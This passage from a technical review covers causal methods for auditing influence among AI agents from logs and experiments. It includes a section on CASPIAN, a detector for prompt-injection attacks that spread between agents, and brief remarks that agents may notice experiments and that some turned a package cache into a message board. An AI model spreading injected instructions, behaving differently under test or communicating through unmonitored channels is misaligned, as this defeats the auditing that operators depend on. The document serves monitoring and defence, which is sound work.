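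According to Jin and Huang, almost all methods for learning Hawkes models assume that the log contains every relevant process. Like the Granger test, these methods can therefore report influence where there is only a hidden common cause.

### Rank tests for hidden processes

Jin and Huang's method looks for hidden processes without knowing in advance how many there are. It divides time into bins much shorter than the agents' response times. As the bin width Δ shrinks, the number of events by agent i in bin n approaches

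N_{i,n} = Δμ_i + Σ_j Σ_k θ_{ij,k} N_{j,n−k} + noise

where θ_{ij,k} is the area under φ_ij in the k-th bin after an event. This is the vector autoregressive model again, with many short steps. The noise is uncorrelated from bin to bin and from agent to agent.

The method first tests whether logged agents can fully explain an agent's activity. Suppose B_n = 0.5A_{n−1} + noise. B_n's covariance with any other logged count is then half of A_{n−1}'s covariance with that count. In a covariance matrix with one row for B_n and one for A_{n−1}, the B_n row is half of the A_{n−1} row and doesn't add to the rank. In general, the analyst takes a row for B_n and a row for every recent count of each candidate agent. If the rank is one less than the number of rows, the candidates include all of B's *parents*, the agents that influence it directly. The smallest candidate set that passes this test is the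 parent set.

When an unlogged agent H drives both B and C, no set of logged agents passes the test for either of them, so the method tests B and C as a pair. Suppose H contributes 0.6H_{n−1} + 0.3H_{n−2} to B and half that, 0.3H_{n−1} + 0.15H_{n−2}, to C. The matrix has 2m + 2 rows, one each for B_n and C_n and m for the previous counts of each agent. Its rank is 2m + 1, where the past counts of B and C account for 2m and H accounts for the remaining one.

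This argument holds only if H's effect fades in the same way for both agents. Jin and Huang therefore assume that φ_ij(u) = a_ij w(u), so the strengths a_ij can differ but all agents share one time profile w. If C reacted more slowly and received 0.1H_{n−1} + 0.4H_{n−2}, H's contributions to the two agents would no longer be proportional and the rank would generally be 2m + 2. Jin and Huang call the assumption "quite general", but it is doubtful for AI agents, because those that check for instructions at different intervals will respond to the same orchestrator at different speeds.

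Jin and Huang prove that correct tests recover the whole graph, including the hidden common causes, if there are no coincidental cancellations and every hidden common cause has at least two suitable *surrogates*, logged agents that it affects without going through another logged agent. The paths from the hidden cause to these surrogates must pass through equal numbers of hidden intermediaries, with no loops along the way.

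The log must also contain a third agent whose activity is related to the hidden agent's, because with only B and C the matrix has 2m columns and its rank can't reach 2m + 1.

The pairwise test seems also to require that B and C have no other logged parents. In the support-desk example, A feeds B and D feeds C, which gives the matrix full rank. The test as stated would therefore miss the orchestrator, even though A and D are what allowed FCI to find it.

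The algorithm alternates between two phases and starts with a list of all logged agents:

1. For each agent on the list, it looks for a parent set among the processes found so far. If it finds one, it removes the agent from the list. It repeats this until nothing changes.
2. It tests every remaining pair for a hidden common cause and merges overlapping pairs, so that B–C and C–E become one hidden process behind all three agents. It puts the hidden process on the list in place of these agents and returns to the first phase.

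Once a hidden process is on the list, later tests use one of its surrogates in its place. The algorithm can therefore find logged agents that influence a hidden one, or a hidden process that drives two others. This is an advantage over methods that don't allow for logged agents influencing hidden ones.

### Results on simulated events and network alarms

Jin and Huang simulated six small graphs, five with hidden processes. With 80,000 bins, the average F1 score was 0.93 for the graph with no hidden processes, 0.92 for a graph with one hidden cause and 0.84 for a graph in which a logged process influenced the hidden one. For a larger graph of 14 processes, the average was 0.58 with 30,000 bins and 0.75 with 80,000. If agents' responses faded over about ten minutes, equivalent bins would be a minute long, and 80,000 bins would cover about 56 days.

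These simulations favoured the method. Each hidden event triggered an average of 0.90 to 0.99 events in every process it directly affected, while the links between logged processes were about half as strong. The scoring was also lenient. If the method found too many hidden processes, Jin and Huang merged them and kept the subset that best matched the truth. An auditor could not do this, and wrongly inferring an unlogged agent could start a long and pointless search.

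The results also depend on the bin width and on the threshold for deciding that a matrix has lost rank. When the bins were three times as wide, the three scores fell to 0.25, 0.59 and 0.40. Jin and Huang tuned the threshold by grid search. With 30,000 bins, a threshold of 0.01 gave a score of 0.88 when nothing was hidden but 0.47 with one hidden cause, while a threshold of 0.20 gave 0.62 and 0.80. The best threshold therefore depends on whether there is a hidden cause, which is what the auditor wants to find out.

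The real data consisted of 34,838 alarms of 18 types from 55 devices in a mobile phone network over eight months. Experts had already established which alarm types trigger which others. Jin and Huang took five types from one device and deleted one, type 7, which triggers types 1 and 3. Their method correctly inferred a hidden process behind types 1 and 3, but missed a direct link from type 1 to type 3.

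The table compares F1 scores on this data with scores on a short simulated log where nothing was hidden. SHP, THP and NPHC fit Hawkes models without hidden processes. RLCD and Hier. Rank look for hidden variables in data without time order.

| Method | Simulated, nothing hidden, 5,000 bins | Alarms, one type hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Huang | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SHP | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| THP | 0.60 | 0.48 |
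| LPCMCI | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| NPHC | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLCD | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Hier. Rank | not tested | 0.00 |

The alarm result is encouraging, but it comes from one device and one hidden process, which was chosen because it had two logged effects. The comparison also favours the new method, since the three Hawkes baselines could not include the hidden process's links. On the short log with nothing hidden, SHP was clearly better, so allowing for hidden processes can give worse results when there are none.

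When Jin and Huang merged the alarms from all 55 devices, their method's score fell to 0.17, probably because the devices behaved differently. An auditor who pooled the logs of several customers' agents would risk the same problem. Computing time may also limit the method, which took 23 minutes with four logged alarm types and almost six hours with 18. In the worst case, the number of tests grows exponentially.

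### What the rank tests miss

The method can't find a hidden agent that drives only one logged agent, because such an agent has too few surrogates. Missing it does little harm to a map of influence, since it is not a common cause. A hidden agent that drives two logged agents at different speeds is a bigger problem, because the method may miss it even though it creates a false impression of influence between them.

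The method also can't identify most unlogged intermediaries. If A's requests reach B through an unlogged relay, the method reports A → B and attributes the relay's effect to A. Jin and Huang can use the length of the delay to count the relays on the shortest path, much as Salehkaleybar and colleagues do, but this assumes that every agent starts to respond in the next bin. With one-second bins, an agent that takes two minutes to answer would look like a chain of about 120 relays.

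Another limit is that φ_ij can't be negative, so the model can't represent *inhibition*, where one agent's event lowers another's rate. A reviewer that tells agents to stop has this effect, as does a shared budget. *MoltNet* found that agents on Moltbook posted more after receiving many upvotes, which a Hawkes process can represent. It also found that they tended to disengage from conflicts, which may be inhibition. If φ_ij could be negative, the formula could give a rate below zero. Replacing negative rates with zero would make the model nonlinear, and the rank tests rely on linearity.

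Scheduled wake-ups violate the model's assumption that each agent has a constant base rate, because an agent on a timer acts in bursts at fixed times. If A wakes on the hour and B wakes ten minutes later, B's events follow A's all day, and the method could easily infer that A influences B when both are only following their timers.

If a shared timer wakes two agents in the same second, their counts rise in the same bin, which violates the model's assumption that noise is uncorrelated between agents. No parent set can then explain either agent's counts, and the pair's matrix has rank 2m instead of 2m + 1, so the algorithm should leave both agents unresolved. With three or more such agents, the rank is 2m + 1 and the algorithm would infer a hidden common cause, which reasonably describes the timer. The simplest remedy is to add the timer's ticks to the log as a separate process. Operators usually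 know their own schedules, but outside auditors may not.

### Graphs without a Hawkes formula

Many of these limits come from the Hawkes formula, which another approach avoids. B is *locally independent* of A given a set S of agents if A's past doesn't help predict whether B is about to act, once the analyst knows the past of S. Local independence is a continuous-time version of Granger non-causality, and it allows inhibition and any pattern of delays. The relation is not symmetric, because A's past may help predict B even if B's past doesn't help predict A.

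A *local independence graph* has an arrow from A to B unless B is locally independent of A given every agent except A, including B itself. If the analyst knows that nothing is hidden, the local independences determine every arrow, even in systems with loops. But Didelez's *Graphical models for marked point processes based on local independence* (2007) warns that the arrows need not be causal without further assumptions. One reason is that some agents may be unlogged.

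*Markov Equivalence of Marginalized Local Independence Graphs* (Mogensen and Hansen, 2018) extends local independence graphs to incomplete logs. If A influences B through an unlogged relay, the graph contains A → B. If an unlogged agent influences both B and C, the graph contains B ↔ C. The same pair can also have B → C and C → B, so a bidirected edge does not rule out influence between the two agents, whereas in FCI's output it does.

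The rule for reading independences off the graph is *μ-separation*, a relative of d-separation. It considers *walks*, which are paths that may visit the same agent more than once. A walk from A to B is open given S if it meets all of these conditions:

- A is not in S.
- The last edge has an arrowhead at B.
- Every collider on the walk is in S or influences an agent in S.
- No other agent along the walk is in S.

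If there is no open walk, B is μ-separated from A given S. Under mild conditions, B is then locally independent of A given S. The arrowhead condition makes the rule asymmetric, since only connections that lead into B can help predict B.

In the support desk example, the graph with the orchestrator unlogged is A → B ↔ C ← D, and each agent also depends on its own past. A's past doesn't help predict C if the analyst knows only C's past, but it does if the analyst also knows B's past, because B is a collider. In the chain A → B → C, A's past would help only while B's past was unknown. This comparison works even if the orchestrator's instructions last all day, whereas a persistent hidden cause made the time-series search much less informative.

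### One graph for all the explanations

Several graphs can imply the same local independences, and these graphs form an equivalence class. Mogensen and Hansen's main theorem is that every such class has a *greatest element*, a member that contains every edge found in any of the others. An analyst can construct it from the independences alone, drawing an edge as solid if it is in every graph of the class and dashed if it is in only some. An edge missing from the greatest element is in none of the graphs.

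For the support desk, correct tests would return A → B ↔ C ← D with every edge solid. FCI left circles at A and D because a hidden cause could have explained their links to B and C. With event times, a hidden cause of A and B would normally make B's past useful for predicting A. The tests would find that it isn't, so the analyst can rule out such a cause.

That conclusion relies on faithfulness, which staggered reactions can break. In the earlier example where A reacts to an orchestrator after one hour and B after two, B's past doesn't help to predict A, because B always reacts later. The analyst would wrongly draw a solid arrow from A to B. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (Mogensen, 2023) studies weaker assumptions and how well different algorithms work under them. An auditor who knows how often each agent checks for instructions could at least identify the arrows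 with this problem.

Mogensen and Hansen illustrate the two kinds of line with a hypothetical model of drug use in which tobacco and alcohol affect hard drug use only through marijuana. Life events and the price of tobacco are unrecorded. Even with perfect tests, the arrow from alcohol to hard drugs is dashed, so a direct effect remains possible, but the absence of an arrow from tobacco to hard drugs rules out a direct effect there. Recording the price of tobacco resolves some of the dashed lines, because the price directly affects only tobacco use. Recording a change that directly affects only one agent, such as a new timer setting, could do the same in an agent log.

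Whether one dashed edge is present can depend on whether a second one is. In another of Mogensen and Hansen's examples, two arrows into the same node are both dashed, but every graph in the class contains at least one of them. An auditor who removed both because neither is proven would get a graph that contradicts the log.

### When the exact answer takes too long

Computing the greatest graph can be very slow. Mogensen (2023), in *Weak equivalence of local independence graphs*, proves that deciding whether two of these graphs imply the same independences is *coNP-complete*. Given an independence that holds in only one of the graphs, a computer can quickly confirm that they differ. But most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always show in polynomial time that no such independence exists. If they are right, any method that recovers the exact class from a log must sometimes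 run an exponential number of tests.

The problem remains difficult even if each agent has few links. The result still holds when no agent is inseparable from more than 16 others, where *inseparable* means that no choice of S makes one locally independent of the other. Such a limit does make polynomial-time learning possible for ordinary partially observed graphs without loops.

Mogensen proposes a weaker form of equivalence, in which two graphs are *k-weakly equivalent* if they have the same independences for every set S with at most k members. For each fixed k, the computations take polynomial time, and every class still has a greatest element. With ten agents, there are 46,080 combinations of an ordered pair and a set S. Limiting S to at most two agents reduces this to 4,140. Smaller sets also make the tests more reliable on short logs, because each test accounts for fewer histories.

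A smaller k leaves more graphs possible, so more edges may be dashed. Raising k can only remove graphs from the class. If the tests are correct, an edge that is solid or missing at k = 2 therefore stays solid or missing at every higher k. An auditor can start with small sets and stop once the edge in question is no longer dashed.

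## What interventions can settle

Some edges stay dashed however many tests an auditor runs on a log, because graphs with and without the edge fit the data equally well. The auditor can tell these graphs apart by deliberately changing an agent's behaviour. The change is an *intervention* only if it is independent of the hidden causes. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the changes at random.

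### Why randomising an agent works

In the earlier two-agent example, A = aH + noise and B = bA + cH + noise, and four different systems of this form gave the same correlation of 0.64. Now suppose the operator sets A's activity each hour to a random number R with variance 1, whatever H demands. The first equation becomes A = R, and the second becomes

B = bR + cH + noise

Multiplying by R and averaging gives b. H still affects B, but it no longer affects A, so the term cH only adds noise. A regression of B on A now gives a different answer for each system:

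| True direct effect b | Regression on the ordinary log | Regression with A randomised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| −0.1 | 0.64 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

If B doesn't influence A, the difference is due to the hidden cause. *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables* (Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim, 2017) uses this kind of comparison, called a *do-see test*, to detect a hidden common cause of two variables that also have a direct edge between them.

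Randomising removes the bias, but a precise estimate still takes a lot of data. In the third system, 300 randomised hours would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06, so an effect of −0.1 could easily look like zero. A test at the 1% level would need about 760 hours to have an even chance of detecting that effect. Even if A has no effect on B, the correlation in the log could come from a hidden cause or from B influencing A. To find out, the operator would have to randomise B as well.

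*Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) calls an intervention *surgical* if it removes every arrow into the chosen variable and changes nothing else in the system. Operators rarely have that much control over a language model, but partial control can be enough. If randomly timed quota cuts lower A's activity by 0.5 on average and B's by 0.15, then b, the effect of A on B, is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The quota serves as an instrument here, so it must affect B only through A.

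### Experiments on running agents

Different interventions measure different kinds of influence.

| Intervention | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Set or throttle A's activity at random | A's total influence, by every route |
| Withhold randomly chosen messages from A to B | Influence through that channel |
| Delay randomly chosen messages | Whether the message affects when B acts |
| Update agents in a random order | Total influence of the update on agents that don't have it yet |
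| Replay a run without A, or with one message changed | Influence in that run only |

An operator can drop a random tenth of A's messages and compare what B does after dropped and delivered ones, provided the log includes the dropped messages. Comparing hours when A wrote with hours when it didn't would let the hidden cause H confound the result again, because H may affect when A writes.

A channel test says nothing about other routes. In the shared-store experiment, for example, there were no direct messages to block.

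Random delays are less disruptive, since every message still arrives. They would help in the case of the orchestrator whose demands reach A after one hour and B after two. If delaying A's messages also delays B's actions, B is responding to A. If B's timing doesn't change, B is probably following the orchestrator or a timer. However, B's actions may depend on what A's messages say but not on when they arrive, so unchanged timing doesn't rule out influence.

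An operator who staggers updates can compare agents that work with already updated agents to agents that work with ones not yet updated. If agents A and B share a base model and get the update on the same day, a change in B could come from its own update rather than from A's influence.

### Replaying a run

An auditor can replay a particular incident with one message changed. Re-running only the recipient's next call measures the message's direct effect on that call. Re-running the whole group from that point also captures the effects that pass through other agents. Either way, the result applies to that task, with those files and memories.

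Sampling makes single replays unreliable. Suppose B approves a refund in 70% of replays with A's message and in 40% without it. One replay of each kind would give different decisions 54% of the time, but two replays that both include A's message would differ 42% of the time. With five replays of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 0.30, as large as the effect. About 33 replays of each kind would give a 50% chance of detecting the effect at the 1% significance level.

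*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes E2-Explainer, which blocks one communication channel at a time and re-runs the group with the agents, prompts and other channels unchanged. It scores each blocked channel by how much the task result worsens and how much more the final answers vary over five runs. A separate model learns from these scores which channels to remove.

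The scores measure how much each channel helps the group, which is not the same as influence. E2-Explainer sets negative effects to zero, so a channel that makes the group's answer worse can score the same as one that does nothing. Like Shen and colleagues' score, it also measures the effect on the group's result rather than on B.

Some "replays" never re-run anything. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the log of a failed run, guesses why an agent acted as it did, proposes a correction and imagines the next three to five turns. On 126 logs from automatically built systems, it picked the decisive step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a simpler prompt. On 58 logs from a hand-built system, the figures were 29.3% and 12.1%. (The paper states that an AI system did about 95% of the work behind it.)

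This is a clear improvement and a sensible way to decide which steps to replay first. But the model predicts the imagined turns from the log, so a hidden cause that misleads a human reader could mislead the model too.

### Direct edges and the number of experiments

Randomising A alone measures its total influence on B. To find out whether A influences B directly, the operator also has to intervene to hold the other agents fixed.

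The earlier system of task lists and tickets, with its unlogged manager H, shows why:

M = A + H + noise

B = M + H + noise

Regressing B on A and M in the ordinary log gives A a coefficient of −0.5 and M a coefficient of 1.5. Both are wrong, because M is a collider. If the operator sets both A and M at random, H no longer affects M, and the coefficients become 0 for A and 1 for M. A therefore has no direct edge to B, which FCI could not establish from the log.

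In general, an operator can randomise every agent except B and see which of them B responds to. Repeating this for each of N agents takes N experiments, each randomising N − 1 agents. When there are hidden causes, N experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, according to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023). Without hidden causes or loops, the corresponding number is log₂N + 1, rounded down, according to *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012).

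An auditor can avoid the worst case by accepting less detail or making more assumptions. A set of experiments is enough to show which agents influence which others, directly or indirectly, if for every ordered pair of agents at least one experiment randomises the first and leaves the second alone. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, prove that any set without this property will fail in some cases.

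Five experiments are enough for ten agents. There are ten ways to choose two experiments out of five, so the operator can randomise each agent in a different pair. For any two agents, each is then randomised in an experiment where the other is not. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows that in linear systems such a design also determines all the direct effects, even with hidden causes and most kinds of loop. The analyst can find a direct effect by subtracting the effects of indirect routes from the total effect. If A's total effect on B is 0.5, and A affects M with strength 0.5 and M affects B with strength 0.6, the direct effect is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

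Without linearity, Kocaoglu and colleagues use the indirect influences to sort the agents into layers, so that each agent is influenced only by earlier layers. They then randomise all the earlier layers at once and watch the next one. This takes one experiment for each step in the longest chain of influence. For 100 agents, the options are:

| What the auditor wants | Main assumption | Experiments |
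|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect influence together | Faithfulness | 9 |
| Direct edges | Linear effects | 9 |
| Direct edges | No loops, longest chain five steps | 14 |
| Direct edges | No hidden causes and no loops | 7 |
| Direct edges | None of these beyond faithfulness | 100 |

Another method from Kocaoglu and colleagues has an upper bound on the number of experiments that grows only with the square of log N if each agent has few direct influences. However, the constants are large. For 100 agents with at most two direct influences each, the bound is more than 1,500 experiments, and it falls below the number the simple method needs only when there are thousands of agents.

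Loops make the task harder. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, prove that loops and hidden causes together can require more and larger experiments than loops alone. Their method recovers all the direct edges and all the hidden common causes, except those behind two agents that directly influence each other in both directions. Feedback between two such agents makes the ordinary log and the experiment differ even without a hidden cause, so a difference in the do-see test is no longer evidence of one. With a linear model, the analyst can still check for a hidden cause by measuring both effects in experiments, subtracting each agent's effect on the other from the ordinary log, and testing whether what remains is correlated.

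### Changes that nobody labelled

Operators often change prompts, tools and quotas without recording the changes as experiments. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a method designed to learn from such changes even when their times and locations are unknown. It needs time series from several *environments*, such as deployments of the same group of agents at several customers.

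A common idea in this field is that a real influence stays the same across environments while a false one varies. A stable hidden cause defeats it. In environment k, regressing B on A's previous activity gives

a_k = W + Γ + Δ_k

where W is A's true effect, Γ is the hidden cause's contribution and Δ_k is the change that an intervention makes to the effect in that environment. If nobody intervenes, an a_k of 0.5 everywhere could mean W = 0.5 and Γ = 0, or the reverse. More environments would only repeat the same number.

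Now suppose that one of five environments gives 0.2 instead of 0.5. GRACE assumes that Γ is the same everywhere and that interventions alter only existing links, so only a real link from A to B could have changed. GRACE splits the coefficients into a shared value and a few deviations, with a penalty λ on the deviations. By the theorem, this finds exactly the q environments out of N where someone changed the link, provided that 0 < q < N/2 and each change is larger than λN/(N − q).

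The lower limit on q ensures that at least one environment has changed, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. The upper limit is needed because GRACE takes the changed value as normal when more than half of the environments change in the same way. In a simulation with five environments, Zhang and colleagues reduced an effect from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. The estimated shared effect was 0.49 with one changed environment, 0.36 with two and 0.07 with three.

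Even then, the formula implies that a link exists, because any difference between environments must come from Δ. The "fewer than half" condition matters for working out which environments changed. Finding the link does not reveal its strength, because the shared value is still W + Γ.

GRACE relies on Γ being stable, which is a strong assumption because Γ depends on how much A varies as well as on how the hidden cause works. In the orchestrator example, the false coefficient of 0.64 is a covariance of 0.64 divided by A's variance of 1. If one customer's agent A has more variation of its own, so that its variance is 2, the coefficient falls to 0.32. This difference could lead GRACE to report a link that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stable hidden mechanism doesn't guarantee a stable Γ. Data from customers with different workloads would probably violate the assumption.

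The table compares GRACE with the best of nine other methods and with LPCMCI. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks every real link above every false one.

| Data | GRACE | Best other method | LPCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.539 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.445 |
| Chemical plant with faults | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.083 |
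| Rivers, one common cause hidden | 0.934 | 0.869 | 0.610 |
| Rivers during a flood | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.563 |

The perfect scores are limited evidence because the simulated systems had only five logged series and followed the model GRACE assumes. All reported values of the paper's other accuracy measure could come from a single graph with 7 of 25 possible links, which suggests that each method was tested on just one small graph. In the other datasets, faults and floods stood in for interventions, so those tests don't show that GRACE can identify real interventions.

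GRACE assumes no feedback from logged agents to an unlogged orchestrator. In simulations, its score fell to 0.32 when this feedback reached a strength of 0.3.

### FCI with experimental data

If the operator knows which agents it changed, a version of FCI can use the experiments directly. F-FCI, from *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds a column for each intervention, with 0 for ordinary rows and 1 for experimental ones, and tests whether other agents' behaviour depends on it. It takes an ordinary log plus data from each experiment and produces a more detailed PAG.

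Experimental data can also suffer from selection. Suppose A and B don't affect each other, and each independently uses many tokens in half of all runs. The log omits every run in which both do, because those runs exceed a limit, so B is a heavy user in a third of the logged runs. If the operator forces A to use few tokens, no run exceeds the limit and B is a heavy user in half of the logged runs, which makes it look as if A influences B.

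F-FCI can recognise this by changing each agent in turn and comparing four results:

| What links A and B | B after changing A | B given A, after changing A | A after changing B | A given B, after changing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A influences B | Differs | Same | Same | Differs |
| Hidden common cause | Same | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Selection | Differs | Same | Differs | Same |

In the token example, B is a heavy user in half of the logged runs where A is light, with or without the intervention, and the same holds with the agents swapped. This is the pattern in the last row. Changing only A would not have distinguished influence from selection, because both have the same entries in the first two columns.

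Luo and colleagues tested F-FCI on simulated systems with two or three hidden causes and two or three selection effects. In most settings, F-FCI had a share of real links among its inferred causal links more than 5% higher than the other methods did. They also applied it to gene experiments, where laboratories keep only cells that pass quality control. The method assumes faithfulness and no loops, and its finer distinctions apply only to pairs where the operator intervened on both agents. Its output also doesn't always show whether a link is direct. An operator who controls the logging can avoid the selection by keeping every run, including those that failed or timed out.

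### When an accident can serve as an experiment

Outside auditors can seldom change other companies' agents, so they may look for a *natural experiment*, an event that changes some agents for reasons unrelated to any hidden causes of the agents' behaviour. To test whether agent A influences agent B, the event must also affect B only through A. Suppose A's model provider has an outage, while B and everything else that affects B use other providers. If B's behaviour changes during the outage, A probably influences it. Auditors can't learn who influences whom from an event that stopped every agent at once, such as the Moltbook outage.

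The harder condition to meet is that the intervention must be independent of the hidden causes. In the system where A has no effect on B, H drives both with strength 0.8. Providers often fail when demand is high, so suppose that H is 0.5 above average during outages and that an outage directly reduces A's activity by 2. A's activity then falls by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and B's rises by 0.4. Dividing B's change by A's gives an estimated effect of −0.25, so A appears to reduce B's activity even though its true effect is zero.

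Policy changes are weaker evidence of influence if the platform introduces them in response to what agents are doing. A posting limit that follows a wave of spam will coincide with whatever caused the spam and with its natural decline. A staged release is more useful if the platform chooses the order arbitrarily, such as by the last digit of an account number, than if it starts with the busiest customers.

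An auditor can check whether the affected agents were already behaving unusually before the event, and whether a similar agent with no connection to A changed at the same time. Passing both checks makes the condition more plausible but doesn't prove it. A single outage counts as one event, however many hours it lasts, because the same accident affects all of those hours.

### Costs, spillovers and agents that notice

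Experiments on working agents do some harm, but small ones can be informative. Suppose A sends B 2,000 messages, and B fails at 10% of its tasks with a message and 20% without one. Dropping 200 messages at random would cause about 20 extra failures, and the measured difference in failure rates would be about 3.4 standard errors from zero. Dropping 1,000 would raise that to 6.3 standard errors but cause about 100 extra failures. When disturbing some agents does more harm than disturbing others, a procedure by Addanki and colleagues randomises the more harmful ones to disturb in as few experiments as possible. For finding direct and indirect influence, the total harm it does is at most twice the minimum.

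Spillovers occur when changing one agent also affects the agents it is compared with. Suppose half the agents at a support desk get a new prompt, and each then takes two more tasks an hour from a shared queue, leaving the other agents with two fewer each. Comparing the two halves gives a difference of four tasks an hour, although giving everyone the prompt would leave the average unchanged. The operator could instead switch the whole desk between the old and new prompts on randomly chosen days, and exclude data from the first hours after each switch, when old work is still in the queue.

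An intervention on A can also affect B without involving A's behaviour. For instance, restarting A might clear a cache that B reads. A useful check is to restart A without changing anything else and see whether B reacts.

Language-model agents may also notice the experiment. An agent that receives an odd message or no reply may become cautious, report a fault or ignore the input, and the operator would then be measuring its response to the test. One agent in the shared-store experiment ignored a wrong value. A plausible false message might still have an effect when a crude one has none.

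The operator can make tests less obvious by using messages that A wrote for similar tasks and keeping delays within the normal range. It can also compare the experiment's unaltered runs with runs from before the experiment. A difference would suggest that the agents were responding to the experiment itself, but finding none wouldn't prove that the altered runs went unnoticed.

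## Results of influence inference on language-model agents

Researchers have started to measure influence and coordination in language-model agents, mostly under the favourable conditions of small groups whose members all appear in the log. Working through the formula in each study shows how an unlogged agent would change the study's result.

### Shuffled data and a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, aiming for a sum equal to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or exchange messages, and didn't know how many others were playing. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts: plain instructions, plain instructions plus a persona for each agent, and personas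 plus a request to think about what the others might guess.

The feedback is a common input to all the agents and the only way they can influence one another, and the log records it in full. If the target is 200 and the sum is 205, an agent that guessed 10 lower would change the feedback for everyone, but if the sum is 260, the same change would not affect anyone. Since any agent can influence all the others, Riedl asked whether the group is more predictable as a whole than its members are separately, rather than who influences whom.

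The measure relies on *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent. Let V_t be the group's error in round t (the sum minus the target), and let X_{k,t} be agent k's guess minus a tenth of the target. The score is

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

A positive score means that the group's current error tells more about its next error than the agents' separate contributions do when added up.

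Riedl checked the scores with *shuffled-data controls*, which recompute a score on scrambled copies of the log and count how often a copy scores as high as the original. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which leaves every sum unchanged but destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, moving all ten agents together, which destroys the longer sequence of moves and reactions.

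About 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Pooling all the groups still gave a highly significant result, because a pooled test can detect many small deviations or a few extreme ones. An auditor with a log from only one group would learn almost nothing from the test.

Riedl's second measure, *synergy*, is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses give together but neither gives alone. About 32% of groups had significant synergy, but which prompts produced it depended on what Riedl first subtracted from the data. The table gives p-values from a version of the analysis that sorted the guesses into three bins. The binary-search baseline is the behaviour of a program that repeatedly halves the range according to the feedback and ignores the other agents.

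| Prompt | Time trends subtracted | Binary-search baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the second column because it removes the patterns that agents would produce by following the feedback independently. That is the right comparison in principle, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when the results in the other column suggest the opposite.

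The differences between prompts are more convincing, because Riedl set the prompts experimentally. When the prompt required agents to think about others, the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but there was no sign of this under the other prompts. The prompt therefore changed how the groups behaved, though it didn't significantly change how often they succeeded.

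If the log omitted one of the ten agents but still recorded the group's error, the formula for S would lose one of the terms it subtracts. Mutual information is never negative, so S would stay the same or rise, and the omission could make the group look more coordinated than it is.

Shuffling can't reveal a hidden common cause either. In the earlier example, where an orchestrator's demands reach A an hour before B, shuffling A's hours would reduce the false correlation of 0.64 to roughly zero. The unshuffled log would then seem to give overwhelming evidence of influence.

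### Transfer entropy and spreading attacks

*Transfer entropy* is a version of Granger causality that doesn't assume linear effects. From A to B, it is

I(A's past; B's present | B's past)

which is the information that A's past gives about B's present once B's own past is known. For Gaussian data this equals −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between A's past and B's present after adjustment for B's past. In the orchestrator example, r is 0.64 and the transfer entropy is 0.26, although the true influence is zero. *Conditional* transfer entropy usually also holds the past of other agents fixed, which removes the false link if the orchestrator is in the log.

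*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind to detect attacks in which a malicious instruction enters through one agent and spreads to others. It covers four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results, and execution data such as response times and errors. For each channel, it estimates how much of the target agent's behaviour is explained by the source agent's activity in the same turn, beyond what a running average of the target's own history explains. It makes these estimates only for pairs of agents connected in a graph of possible links.

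The appendix explains that "causal influence" here means directed predictive dependence. CASPIAN's measure doesn't hold the other agents' activity fixed, so an orchestrator could create a false link between two agents it instructs, even if its own activity is logged. Venkatesh and colleagues say that conditioning on the target's history reduces false influence from shared prompts and context. This should help with instructions that stay the same, but less with new ones, which aren't in the history yet. The graph of possible links is a stronger control because it excludes pairs with no known channel, but it would also exclude real influence through an unknown channel, such as the package cache that agents turned into a message board.

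The evaluation used 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run on four software frameworks for groups of agents. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a random attack run gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On the framework AutoGen, CASPIAN had an AUROC of 0.942, and the best competing method had 0.818. At a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks. Its results for agents that debate each other are less clear, because one table gives an AUROC of 0.915 and another gives 0.875, while the AUROCs for individual types of attack range from 0.858 to 0.894.

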